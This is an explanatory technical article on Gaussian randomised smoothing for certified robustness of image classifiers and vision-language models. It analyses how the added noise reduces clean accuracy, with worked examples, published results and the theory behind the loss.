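# Gaussian smoothing of model features: what it costs in clean accuracy and how far learned corrections repair it

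## What Gaussian smoothing does, and three meanings of clean accuracy

Gaussian smoothing is a method for making a machine-learning model provably resistant to small changes in its input. It adds fresh random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and combines the results into one output. A theorem limits how much a small change in the input can change that output. However, the model now receives noisy inputs even when nobody has tampered with the original, and it usually makes more mistakes on them. Measuring this loss requires a definition of "clean accuracy" for a smoothed model, because the phrase can refer to accuracy with the noise switched off or on.

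### Attacks, encoders and features

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a model give a wrong answer. In a well-known example, reproduced in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022), a network labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after an attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixels. Such attacks can eliminate almost all of a model's accuracy. *Provable Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models via Feature Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also accepts images. The attack cut the model's accuracy at classifying photographs from 92.4% to 3.8%, according to the revised version of the paper, whose numbers differ from the first version's.

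The usual measure of a perturbation's size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel over its whole range. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the same length spread evenly over 1,000 pixels changes each by only 8 steps out of 255.

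Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of animals into ten classes. Its encoder turns a photograph into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and its head uses that vector to choose a class. A simple head stores one reference vector per class and picks the class whose reference vector is closest in direction to the feature vector. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, divided by both their lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For example, in two dimensions, a photograph of a panda might have the feature vector (0.8, 0.6), while the reference vectors are (1, 0) for panda and (0, 1) for gibbon. The similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the head picks "panda". An attacker who can rotate the feature vector a little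 over eight degrees toward the gibbon vector can change the answer to "gibbon".

### Smoothing a classifier by majority vote

Cohen and colleagues gave the method its standard form for classifiers, under the name randomised smoothing. Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed the same procedure earlier, with a looser guarantee. Write f for the original classifier and x for the panda photograph. The procedure adds to every pixel value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. It runs f on the noisy copy and records the class, then repeats this with fresh noise, n times in all, and returns the class with the most votes. With unlimited copies, the vote defines the smoothed classifier g:

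g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

N(0, σ²I) denotes the noise just described, which is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 97, whereas the perturbations have lengths around 1 or less. A perturbation that small barely moves the cloud of noisy copies relative to its width, so the vote hardly changes.

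How far the centre can move before the vote might change depends on how clear the vote is. Let pA be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the winning class and pB the probability for the runner-up. The certified radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

and no perturbation shorter than R can change the answer of g. The symbol Φ stands for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) is −1.04. If 80% of the noisy copies of the panda come out as "panda" and 15% as "gibbon" at σ = 0.25, then R = 0.125 × (0.84 + 1.04), or about 0.235. More noise widens the radius only while the vote holds up. Should the panda share drop to 60% at σ = 0.5, with all other votes going to "gibbon", the radius shrinks to about 0.13.

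The two-class case shows where the formula comes from. An attacker moves the cloud of noisy copies by a perturbation δ. We know only one thing about f, that a share pA of the original cloud falls in its panda region. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical hypothesis testing, the region that would lose the most from the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the attacker pushes the cloud straight out of it. In this worst case the panda share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. With pA = 0.8 and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.1 leaves at least 67% of the votes with "panda", and one of length 0.2 leaves at least 52%. This worst-case share falls to one half at ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(pA), here 0.21, as the general formula gives for pB = 1 − pA.

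The argument doesn't depend on how f works inside, so the guarantee applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that pA and pB alone are not enough to certify a larger radius. For a particular model, however, the radius is only a lower bound on robustness. They construct a classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same everywhere, but for which the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

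### Estimating the vote, and abstaining

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so both the answer and the radius have to come from samples. To predict, Cohen and colleagues count the votes for the two leading classes and test whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split. If it could, the procedure abstains. They set the permitted error rate to 0.1%, so the procedure returns a class other than the true answer of g at most once in a thousand runs. With 100 copies and votes for only two classes, the leading class needs at least 67 votes for the procedure to return an answer.

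On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with σ = 0.25, this procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The extra copies raised accuracy only slightly, because most of the images it abstained on at 100 copies were ones the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway. However, an attacker can exploit abstention with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which may leave g's output unchanged but make the sampled vote so close that the procedure abstains.

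Certifying a radius takes many more copies. Cohen and colleagues use 100 to guess the winning class and a fresh 100,000 to compute a lower limit for pA at 99.9% confidence. They then set pB to one minus that limit, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). They abstain if the limit is one half or less. For the panda, 80,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower limit of about 0.796 and a radius of about 0.207, against 0.235 from the exact probabilities. The number of copies also caps the radius, at about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 agree.

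### Averaging features instead of counting votes

A vote discards how confident the model was on each copy. Anderson and colleagues describe a version that keeps this information by averaging the class scores over the noisy copies and picking the class with the highest average. The radius formula is the same, except that average scores replace pA and pB. The two versions can pick different classes. Suppose that 60 of 100 copies give "panda" a score of 0.55 and "gibbon" 0.45, while the other 40 give "gibbon" 0.95 and "panda" 0.05. Voting picks "panda" by 60 to 40, but averaging picks "gibbon", with an average score of 0.65 to 0.35 for "panda".

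Xia and colleagues move the averaging one stage earlier, to the output of the encoder. Their smoothed encoder is

smoothed feature of x = average of encoder(x + ε) over ε ~ N(0, σ²I),

where the encoder scales every feature vector to length 1 before the averaging. The average itself is generally shorter. The features (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both have length 1, and their average, (0.8, 0), has length 0.8. Since cosine similarity ignores length, the comparison with the reference vectors still works.

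Despite its name, feature-space smoothing adds noise to the pixels, as randomised smoothing does, and then averages the resulting features. The noise must enter at the pixels for the guarantee to cover changes to the pixels, because the proof relies on a pixel perturbation shifting the cloud of noisy inputs by the perturbation's length. Noise added to the features would protect against small movements of the features, but a small change in the pixels can move the features a long way. Anderson and colleagues mention one intermediate variant, in which Pfrommer and colleagues first reduce the input to fewer dimensions and add the Gaussian noise there.

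Averaging features does not require the output to be a class, so it also works for models that write captions or retrieve texts. It guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the attacked and the clean feature. It also runs the head only once per input, which matters when the head is a large language model. In the revised version of the paper, LLaVA takes 0.53 seconds per image with one noisy copy, 0.89 with eight and 4.04 with 64.

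The theorem concerns the exact smoothed feature, but an average of eight features is only a rough estimate of it. Xia and colleagues draw 10,000 noisy copies per image when they certify an encoder and eight when they run LLaVA on its tasks. Unlike the vote, the feature average has no built-in test that makes it abstain when the estimate is poor.

### Three accuracies for one model

Three measurements on unattacked inputs can each be taken as the accuracy of a smoothed model. Base clean accuracy is the accuracy of the original model with no noise added. Noisy accuracy is the accuracy of a model on single noisy copies of the inputs, without voting or averaging. Smoothed clean accuracy is the accuracy of the complete smoothed model, with noise added and its votes or features combined.

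The invented figures below show how much the three measures of clean accuracy can differ. The animal classifier runs on 100 unattacked photographs with σ = 0.25, and the photographs are divided into five groups by how noise affects the model's predictions. Within each group, all misclassified noisy copies are assigned to the same wrong class. The radii do not account for sampling error.

| Group | Photographs | Original model, no noise | Noisy copies classified correctly | Majority vote | Certified radius |
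|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | correct | 95% | correct | 0.41 |
| B | 20 | correct | 65% | correct | 0.10 |
| C | 12 | correct | 30% | wrong | – |
| D | 6 | wrong | 10% | wrong | – |
| E | 2 | wrong | 70% | correct | 0.13 |
| **Accuracy** | 100 | **92%** | **75.6%** | **82%** | |

Smoothing lowers this classifier's accuracy by ten points, from 92% to 82%. It introduces errors on the twelve photographs in group C and corrects the errors on the two in group E. Quoting 92% as the defended system's clean accuracy would hide the loss, and quoting 75.6% would exaggerate it, because the vote can still classify a photograph correctly when a sizeable minority of its noisy copies are misclassified. Only the 82% figure describes the system that carries the guarantee. An operator cannot recover the lost ten points by switching off the noise for unattacked inputs, because that would require knowing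 in advance which inputs are unattacked.

Even reaching 82% requires enough copies of each photograph. With only 100, a typical split in group B is 65 to 35, just short of the threshold for an answer, so the procedure would abstain on many of those photographs. Abstentions count as errors, so the measured accuracy would drop well below 82%. Using 1,000 copies avoids this problem.

Noisy accuracy can be higher or lower than smoothed clean accuracy, so it is not a reliable substitute. If half of the photographs kept 100% of their votes for the correct class and the other half kept 45%, with the rest going to one wrong class, noisy accuracy would be 72.5% and smoothed clean accuracy 50%. Noisy accuracy can also be lower, as with a two-class linear classifier, which divides the inputs by a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing does not change this classifier's answers at any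 noise level, so its smoothed clean accuracy equals its base clean accuracy. Its noisy accuracy still falls, because noise moves some copies across the boundary. At σ = 0.25, a correctly classified photograph 0.25 from the boundary has about 16% of its noisy copies on the wrong side, but the majority vote is still correct in the limit of many copies.

Certified accuracy also accounts for an attacker. At radius r, it is the share of test inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In the table, it is 82% at r = 0, the same as the smoothed clean accuracy. It falls to 62% at r = 0.1, where groups A and E remain (group B's radius is 0.096 before rounding), then to 60% at r = 0.25 and zero at r = 0.5. In published results, certified accuracy at radius zero always refers to the model with its noise on, whatever the neighbouring column reports.

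In the revised version of their paper, Xia and colleagues apply randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5 to CLIP, an encoder trained on pairs of images and texts, with their own correction modules attached. They list "Clean Acc." as 95.6% and certified accuracy at radius zero as 86.8%. Certified accuracy counts an image as wrong if the top class wins without an absolute majority of the votes, so smoothed clean accuracy may be a little higher than 86.8%. But the same smoothed classifier scores 86.6% under a weak attack, which also suggests that its clean accuracy is near 87% and that the 95.6% was measured without noise. In their results for LLaVA on image classification, "Cln. ACC" is 92.4% for both the original model and the smoothed one. If the noise was on for the second of these figures, smoothing did not reduce accuracy on these photographs. If it was off, the match shows only that the added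 modules do not reduce accuracy when there is no noise.

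## How much clean accuracy the noise costs before any repair

Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by measuring all three accuracies together. They choose a noise level σ and a set of labelled inputs, then run the original model on each input without noise and on, say, 1,000 noisy copies of it. They use the same copies to calculate both the noisy accuracy and the smoothed clean accuracy. The clean accuracy lost to smoothing is the base clean accuracy minus the smoothed clean accuracy.

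Keeping the result for each input is important when the test set is small. Suppose noise lowers a model's accuracy on 100 questions from 54% to 44%. If the noise made ten right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, a split at least that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.002 by chance. If it made twenty right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the net loss would be the same, but the probability would be about 0.1.

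The evaluators repeat the measurement at several noise levels σ, such as 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A run at σ = 0 is an easy check on the code, because all three accuracies must then agree. The evaluators must add the noise before the model rescales the pixel values, as Cohen and colleagues do in most of their experiments. Otherwise, σ will no longer refer to pixel values between 0 and 1.

The same σ does more damage to a small image than to a large one. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so an image with twice the width and height can tolerate twice the noise. By the same arithmetic, σ = 0.25 on a 32 × 32 image corresponds to σ = 1.75 on a 224 × 224 image.

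Results by class are necessary because average accuracy can hide a classifier's collapse to a single prediction. A ten-class classifier that labels every noisy photograph "frog" has an accuracy of 10% overall, with 100% on frogs and 0% on every other class. Results by task also matter, since noise that leaves the main object recognisable may still remove details needed for a caption.

### Classifiers trained on noise

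Cohen and colleagues published the standard early measurements in 2019, using ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. All the figures below give the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images, measured as certified accuracy at radius zero.

| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | – |
| 0.25 | 77% | 67% |
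| 0.50 | 66% | 57% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 44% |

The CIFAR-10 figures cover the full test set. The ImageNet figures come from 500 photographs, so each has a margin of error of about four points. Voting without certification on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 gave 65% accuracy with 100 copies per photograph and 69% with 10,000.

More noise lowers accuracy but allows certification at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, the classifier with σ = 0.25 certifies no photographs at radius 1, while the classifier with σ = 0.5 certifies 22%.

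However, Cohen and colleagues had already adapted these classifiers to noise by training a separate network for each noise level on images with that level of noise. They did this because a network trained only on clean photographs has not learned to classify noisy ones. The differences between rows therefore do not show how one fixed model's accuracy changes as the noise increases. The tables also omit the clean accuracy of an ordinary network without smoothing, which is needed to calculate the total accuracy lost.

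### Pretrained classifiers without noise training

Smoothing an ordinary pretrained classifier gives much worse results. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Denoised Smoothing* as a baseline for their method, which removes noise from the image before classification. They took standard ImageNet classifiers from the PyTorch library, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, and smoothed them without any changes.

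Their results are arranged by certified radius and don't list σ, but it can be inferred. With 10,000 copies per image, no radius can exceed about 3.2σ, so the entries for radii 0.5 and 0.75 need more noise than σ = 0.12. According to the discussion, the radius-0.5 result uses σ = 0.25. The remaining entries must then use σ = 0.12 in some cases and σ = 0.5 or above in others.

| Smoothed clean accuracy on ImageNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
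|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 (inferred) | 37% | 44% | 49% |
| σ = 0.25 (inferred) | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| σ = 0.5 or above (inferred) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At σ = 0.25, the unmodified ResNet-50 reaches 12% accuracy, whereas Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 reaches 67%. The two groups used different numbers of copies, but that cannot account for the 55-point gap. Most of the accuracy loss at this noise level therefore comes from the lack of training on noise, since the noisy photographs still contain enough information for a noise-trained network to classify two thirds of them correctly.

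Salman and colleagues report smoothed clean accuracy between 9% and 16% in every entry for a standard 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. Random guessing would give 10%.

### Vision-language models

Current vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, lose less than these older classifiers. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with noise of σ = 0.25 in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, the revised version of their paper. The table gives base clean accuracy, then noisy accuracy, before any smoothing or repair. FARE and TeCoA are replacement image encoders trained adversarially, meaning that their developers generated attacks during training and taught the encoders to withstand them.

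| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Classification (500 images) | Captioning (100 images) | Visual questions (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4% → 80.4% | 92% → 69% | 54% → 44% |
| FARE | 93.4% → 72.8% | 85% → 62% | 49% → 38% |
| TeCoA | 88.2% → 59.2% | 76% → 46% | 38% → 32% |

With its original encoder, LLaVA loses 12 points in classification, 23 in captioning and 10 on visual questions. The classification test has only ten classes, so its figures are not comparable with accuracies over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The visual questions are multiple-choice, and Xia and colleagues note that models can often answer them from the text alone. That probably limits the damage from noise too, because the noise affects only the image.

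Captioning accuracy, unlike the other two, measures agreement with the original model more than correctness. A language model compares each caption with the one that the original LLaVA wrote for the clean image, and the caption counts as correct if their similarity score is at least 0.5. A caption can therefore repeat the original model's mistake and pass. Even without noise, the original model scores only 92% against its own earlier captions. Noise lowers the average similarity from 0.75 to 0.56, so the loss isn't just from captions slipping below the threshold.

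OpenFlamingo-9B shows a similar loss in captioning. Noise lowers the base model's clean accuracy from 81% to 55%, compared with a drop from 75% to 47% with FARE and from 65% to 30% with TeCoA.

Errors by the judging model can make such losses look smaller than they are. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of error in a related setting in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. Their method runs a vision-language model on many noisy copies of an image, then uses a second language model to group answers with the same meaning, and each group counts as one class in the vote. Without the grouping, equivalent answers with different wording would split the vote.

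Suppose the judge misclassifies a share e of answers, equally often in both directions. If the true share of correct answers is p, the measured share is

q = e + p(1 − 2e).

A judge with a 5% error rate therefore shrinks every difference by a tenth, so a measured loss of 23 points would mean a true loss of about 25.6. The 5% is an illustration, because Xia and colleagues give no error rate for their judge.

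The choice of classes also determines what smoothed clean accuracy measures. In one version of Seferis and colleagues' method, the judge sorts answers only into "harmful" and "harmless". A smoothed model could keep the same label on every image even if its descriptions became much worse.

### Why resistance to attacks need not help against noise

In classification, the adversarially trained encoders FARE and TeCoA lose 20.6 and 29 points of clean accuracy, while the original encoder loses 12. The gap is smaller in the other tasks. FARE and the original both lose 23 points in captioning, and the differences on visual questions amount to a few answers out of 100. Under M-Attack, one of the three attacks that Xia and colleagues tried, the original's classification accuracy is only 8.2%, compared with 55.4% for FARE and 67.4% for TeCoA.

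One reason is that the noise is larger than the attack's changes. M-Attack can alter each pixel value by at most 16/255, or about 0.063, while noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation about four times as large. Adversarial training prepares an encoder for changes up to a chosen bound, with no guarantee that it will withstand much larger ones.

Attacks and noise also affect a model differently. For example, suppose two linear classifiers each add up weighted pixel values and output "panda" if the total is positive. Classifier A uses one pixel with weight 1, and classifier B uses 16 pixels with weight 0.2 each. Both give the same photograph a score of 0.15.

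- An attacker who can change each pixel value by 0.063 lowers A's score by at most 0.063, which leaves the answer intact. The same attacker can lower B's score by 16 × 0.2 × 0.063, or about 0.20, and change its answer.
- Noise with σ = 0.25 gives A's score a standard deviation of 0.25. For B it is only 0.25 × 0.2 × √16 = 0.20, because independent changes partly cancel. A misclassifies about 27% of noisy copies and B about 23%.

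A resists the attack better, and B resists the noise better. This example depends on limiting how much the attack can change each pixel. If the attack were limited by Euclidean length instead, a linear classifier that resisted the attack better would also resist the noise better, but neural networks are not linear.

The smoothing guarantee turns consistency under noise into resistance to attacks, but no corresponding theorem proves the converse.

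We can only guess which of these mechanisms explains the losses of FARE and TeCoA. Xia and colleagues suggest that these encoders have poor accuracy under strong attacks because adversarial training shifts their features away from the usual distribution. The same shift might make noisy features harder for the language model to interpret. But the shift alone does not always reduce accuracy, because before noise is added, FARE has slightly higher clean classification accuracy than the original encoder, even though it loses more under noise. A direct test would compare how far the same noise moves each encoder's features, and then how often a head trained separately for that encoder still gives the right answer.

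### Other encoders

Xia and colleagues publish certified results without repair for three newer or widely used encoders trained on images and text. These results can be converted into a measure of fidelity, although they are not noisy accuracy or smoothed clean accuracy. The certificate for a feature depends on σ, attack length, and the average cosine similarity between noisy and clean features. At σ = 0.25, an image passes the test for attacks of length 0.125 only if that average exceeds about 0.76.

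Of 2,500 ImageNet photographs, 59.2% pass the test with SigLIP 2, 41.0% with CLIP and 16.2% with EVA-CLIP. At σ = 0.5, the test requires an average similarity of only about 0.64, yet the shares fall to 51.8%, 35.6% and 2.6%. The same noise level therefore reduces fidelity much more in some encoders than in others. Because the three encoders differ in both size and design, this comparison can't show which property makes SigLIP 2 less sensitive to noise.

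A feature can move some distance without ending up closer to another class than to its own, so lower fidelity does not always produce a wrong answer. For CLIP at σ = 0.5, the unrepaired smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 45.3% at radius 0.25. Its smoothed clean accuracy is therefore at least 45.3%, but the certificate sets no upper limit.

When LLaVA's encoder is smoothed with eight copies at σ = 0.25 and not repaired, its classification accuracy is 66.2% to 70.4% under the three attacks. Unless an attack improves accuracy, its clean accuracy should then lie roughly between 70% and the base model's 92.4%. The noisy accuracy of 80.4% falls within that range but does not narrow it, because averaging may or may not bring the noisy features back toward the clean one.

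## Why noise distorts features, and whether the loss is unavoidable

Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ moves an image with d pixel values a distance of about σ√d. At σ = 0.25, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels moves about 97, far more than the perturbations the noise protects against. The encoder therefore receives inputs a long way from its training photographs.

The distance between a noisy copy and the original also hardly varies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) call this the "thin shell" phenomenon in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*. The noise density is highest at zero, but the volume at distance r grows as r^(d−1), so nearly all noisy copies end up at almost the same distance from the original. At σ = 0.25 this distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.18, and the encoder practically never receives an input close to the clean photograph. Zhang and colleagues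 propose concentrating the noise more toward the centre by multiplying the Gaussian density by ‖z‖^(−k), where ‖z‖ is the length of the noise. For photographs, k has to be very large to have much effect, since even k = d/2 only reduces the shell's radius from 97 to about 69.

A distance of 97 is large even compared with the distance between two different photographs. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) gives a standard deviation of about 0.23 for ImageNet's pixel values, which puts two unrelated photographs of this size roughly 120 apart. But the noise goes in a random direction. Along any one line, such as the line from a panda photograph to a gibbon photograph, its standard deviation is only 0.25, while the midpoint is about 60 from either photograph, so the noisy panda is still easy to tell from the gibbon in principle. However,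 training an encoder only on clean photographs does not push it to ignore changes in all the other directions.

### Scatter and displacement

Noise spreads the features around their average (scatter) and shifts the direction of that average away from the clean feature (displacement). Averaging the noisy features removes scatter but not displacement.

Suppose a panda photograph has the clean feature (1, 0), and the head's reference vectors are (1, 0) for panda and (0.6, 0.8) for gibbon. Encoder A maps half of the photograph's noisy copies to (0.8, 0.6) and the other half to (0.8, −0.6). Encoder B maps every noisy copy to (0.8, 0.6).

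| | Encoder A (scatter) | Encoder B (displacement) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity of noisy features to the clean feature | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average of the noisy features | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Length of the average | 0.8 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity of the average to the clean feature | 1 | 0.8 |
| Noisy copies classified as panda | 50% | 0% |
| Answer of the smoothed model | panda | gibbon |

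The mean cosine similarity is the same for both encoders, although only encoder B makes the smoothed model wrong. For features of length 1, it is the product of two quantities:

mean cosine similarity = length of the average × cosine similarity of the average to the clean feature.

The length of the average noisy feature measures scatter, and its cosine similarity to the clean feature measures displacement. The mean cosine similarity alone doesn't separate the two. For example, if an image just passes Xia and colleagues' test at σ = 0.25, with a mean of 0.76, its average noisy feature could be anywhere from 0 to about 40 degrees from the clean one.

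The average is shorter than 1 because its squared length equals the average cosine similarity between two independent noisy features. With encoder A, half of all pairs agree and have similarity 1, while the other half have similarity 0.28. The average similarity is therefore 0.64, which gives a length of 0.8. The average keeps its full length only if all noisy features coincide. The shortening matters only to a head that uses the raw vector, because that head receives shorter features than it did in training unless the operator rescales them.

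Encoder A's average typically points about 15 degrees away from the clean feature with eight copies, because some scatter remains, and about 0.4 degrees away with 10,000. Encoder B's average stays 37 degrees away regardless of the number of copies, so only a change to the model, such as a learned correction after the encoder, can bring it back to the clean feature.

### Slope causes scatter, curvature causes displacement

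A Taylor expansion shows where displacement comes from. Let f(x) be one entry of the feature vector. For small noise ε,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·ε + ½ εᵀH(x)ε,

where ∇f contains the slopes of f with respect to each pixel value and H contains the second derivatives. The slope term averages to zero, because ε and −ε are equally likely. In the last term, noise values at different pixels are independent and their products average to zero, which leaves only the squares, each with average σ². Hence

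E f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + (σ²/2) Δf(x),

where Δf, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives over all pixel values. The slope still matters for individual copies, whose variance is about σ²‖∇f‖². A steep but straight encoder therefore produces scatter without shifting the average, and a curved one shifts it.

Features of length 1 lie on a sphere, so they always have some curvature. The part of the shift that points toward the centre of the sphere shortens the average, and the part at right angles to the clean feature displaces it. For example, suppose an encoder turns a single input value t into (cos 2t, sin 2t), with t = 0 for the clean input and σ = 0.25. The features spread symmetrically on either side of the clean feature, so the average is not displaced. The exact average is (0.882, 0), and the expansion gives (0.875, 0).

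For a photograph, the Laplacian adds up 150,528 second derivatives, so tiny curvatures can produce a large shift. If each second derivative were 0.0001, the shift at σ = 0.25 would be about 0.47, almost half the length of the feature vector. With shifts this large, the terms that the expansion leaves out matter too. Many networks also consist of piecewise linear units, whose second derivatives are zero except at the joins. The expansion explains the mechanism, but evaluators have to measure the shift at practical noise levels.

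At every noise level, the smoothed feature changes with σ² at a rate exactly equal to half its own Laplacian. Heat spreading through a metal plate follows the same equation, and the smallest hot spots fade first. Smoothing has a similar effect on the regions of input space that a classifier assigns to each class.

### Small class regions disappear

Suppose a classifier takes one number as input and outputs "panda" if it lies within w of zero, and "gibbon" otherwise. For an input at zero, the panda share of the vote is 2Φ(w/σ) − 1. This share drops below one half once σ exceeds about 1.48w, and the smoothed classifier then never outputs "panda". The panda region shrinks as σ rises toward that threshold. With w = 0.2, noise of σ = 0.25 reduces the region's half-width to about 0.15, and σ = 0.3 eliminates it.

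In many dimensions, a ball-shaped region vanishes at a much lower noise level. Noisy copies of the centre lie about σ√d away, so the ball needs a radius of about σ√d to contain most of them. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that a ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions but at σ = 0.141 in 50. For the 224-by-224 photograph at σ = 0.25, the ball would need a radius of about 97. They also show that, in a two-class problem, any region entirely within the range of valid pixel values vanishes by σ = 0.708, whatever the dimension.

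However, class regions need not be balls, and they can extend beyond valid pixel values. A region that is narrow in one direction and unlimited in all others behaves like the interval, so it survives until σ = 1.48w in any dimension. A half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, does not shrink at all. Mohapatra and colleagues also examine cones, whose tips retreat in proportion to σ. They prove that a region shrinks under enough noise if it fits inside a sufficiently narrow cone. This condition is mild, since the angle between the cone's axis and its side can be up to 83.2° for CIFAR-10 and 75.2° for ImageNet. They did not measure the shapes of regions in real networks, so their theorems explain how a loss can arise but not how much of it arises this way.

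Their experiments do show that some classes lose much more accuracy than others. The table gives per-class accuracy for ordinary networks that Cohen and colleagues released, smoothed without training on noise.

| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10: lowest class | median | highest | ImageNet: lowest class | median | highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 91% | 96% | 14% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.12 | 0% | 15% | 100% | 0% | 52% | 96% |
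| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 0% | 10% | 82% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 56% |

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, accuracy is 98% on one class and 0% on more than three quarters of the classes, as happens when a classifier collapses to predicting one class.

Training on noise reduces the imbalance without eliminating it. Mohapatra and colleagues found that class accuracies ranged from 68% to 93% for CIFAR-10 networks trained and smoothed at σ = 0.12, and from 21% to 73% at σ = 1. Cats had the lowest accuracy at both noise levels. The average radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.07 at σ = 1. But if misclassified images count as zero, the average radius peaks at about 0.5 and falls to 0.32 by σ = 3.

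Using more noisy copies of each image during training helped only up to a point. At σ = 0.25, the worst class improved from 55% with one copy to 68% with ten, but dropped to 48% with 50 copies.

One reason is that noise training aims to maximize accuracy on single noisy copies, whereas the smoothed classifier is correct whenever the right class wins the majority vote over many copies. Suppose 60 pandas all have the value 0, 40 gibbons all have the value −1, and σ = 2. The boundary with the highest accuracy on single copies lies at about −2.1, because pandas are more common. Only 29% of the gibbons' noisy copies then fall on the gibbon side, so the smoothed classifier labels all 100 animals "panda" and gets 40 wrong. A boundary at −0.5 classifies slightly fewer single copies correctly (60% instead of 63%), but the majority vote is then correct for all 100 animals. Mohapatra and colleagues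 prove that a similar bias can arise between equally common classes if a small part of one class lies far from the rest.

### What the impossibility results cover

Gao and colleagues' more general explanation for the loss of accuracy is that smoothing may leave a model unable to reproduce some ways of labelling the data. They prove this for a simplified model of noise training, in which the label predicted for each training image depends on the labels of all training images, weighted by the noise density at the distance between them. At low noise levels, an image's own weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others, so the model can reproduce any labelling. Above a critical noise level, the others' combined weight is greater for at least one image, and the model can no longer give that image a label different from all the rest.

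The critical level depends on how close together the images are. Under Gaussian noise, an image at distance s has weight exp(−s²/2σ²), compared with 1 for the original image. ImageNet has about 1.23 million training photographs. At σ = 0.25, the others could together outweigh one photograph only if they all lay within about 1.3 of it, a difference of less than one step out of 255 per pixel value. A smaller group would have to be even closer. This mechanism therefore cannot explain the losses on ImageNet at that noise level, except for near-duplicates.

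To test the theory, Gao and colleagues trained a small network on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with random labels, in 30 trials. Without noise, the network learned every training label. Its training accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while its test accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of random guessing. The drop in training accuracy fits the theorem, but the network may also have failed to find a solution that existed. Random labels are also an especially hard case, because very similar images can get different labels, whereas their real labels usually agree.

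Other impossibility results concern the number of dimensions. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks measured by norms other than Euclidean length, such as ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 is small in the ℓ∞ norm, but on a 224-by-224 photograph its Euclidean length is about 12. Even with 99% of the vote for the correct class, certifying a radius of 12 requires noise of σ = 5.2, more than five times the range of pixel values.

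Blum and colleagues prove that no other noise distribution avoids this problem if the guarantee must hold for every base classifier. For ℓ∞ attacks, the variance of the noise at almost every pixel must grow in proportion to the input dimension d. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), Kumar and colleagues reach a matching conclusion for a large class of distributions that add independent noise to each pixel. The ℓp norms include the Euclidean length (p = 2) and, as p goes to infinity, the ℓ∞ norm. For p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify decreases at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so this limit does not tighten for Euclidean attacks as d grows.

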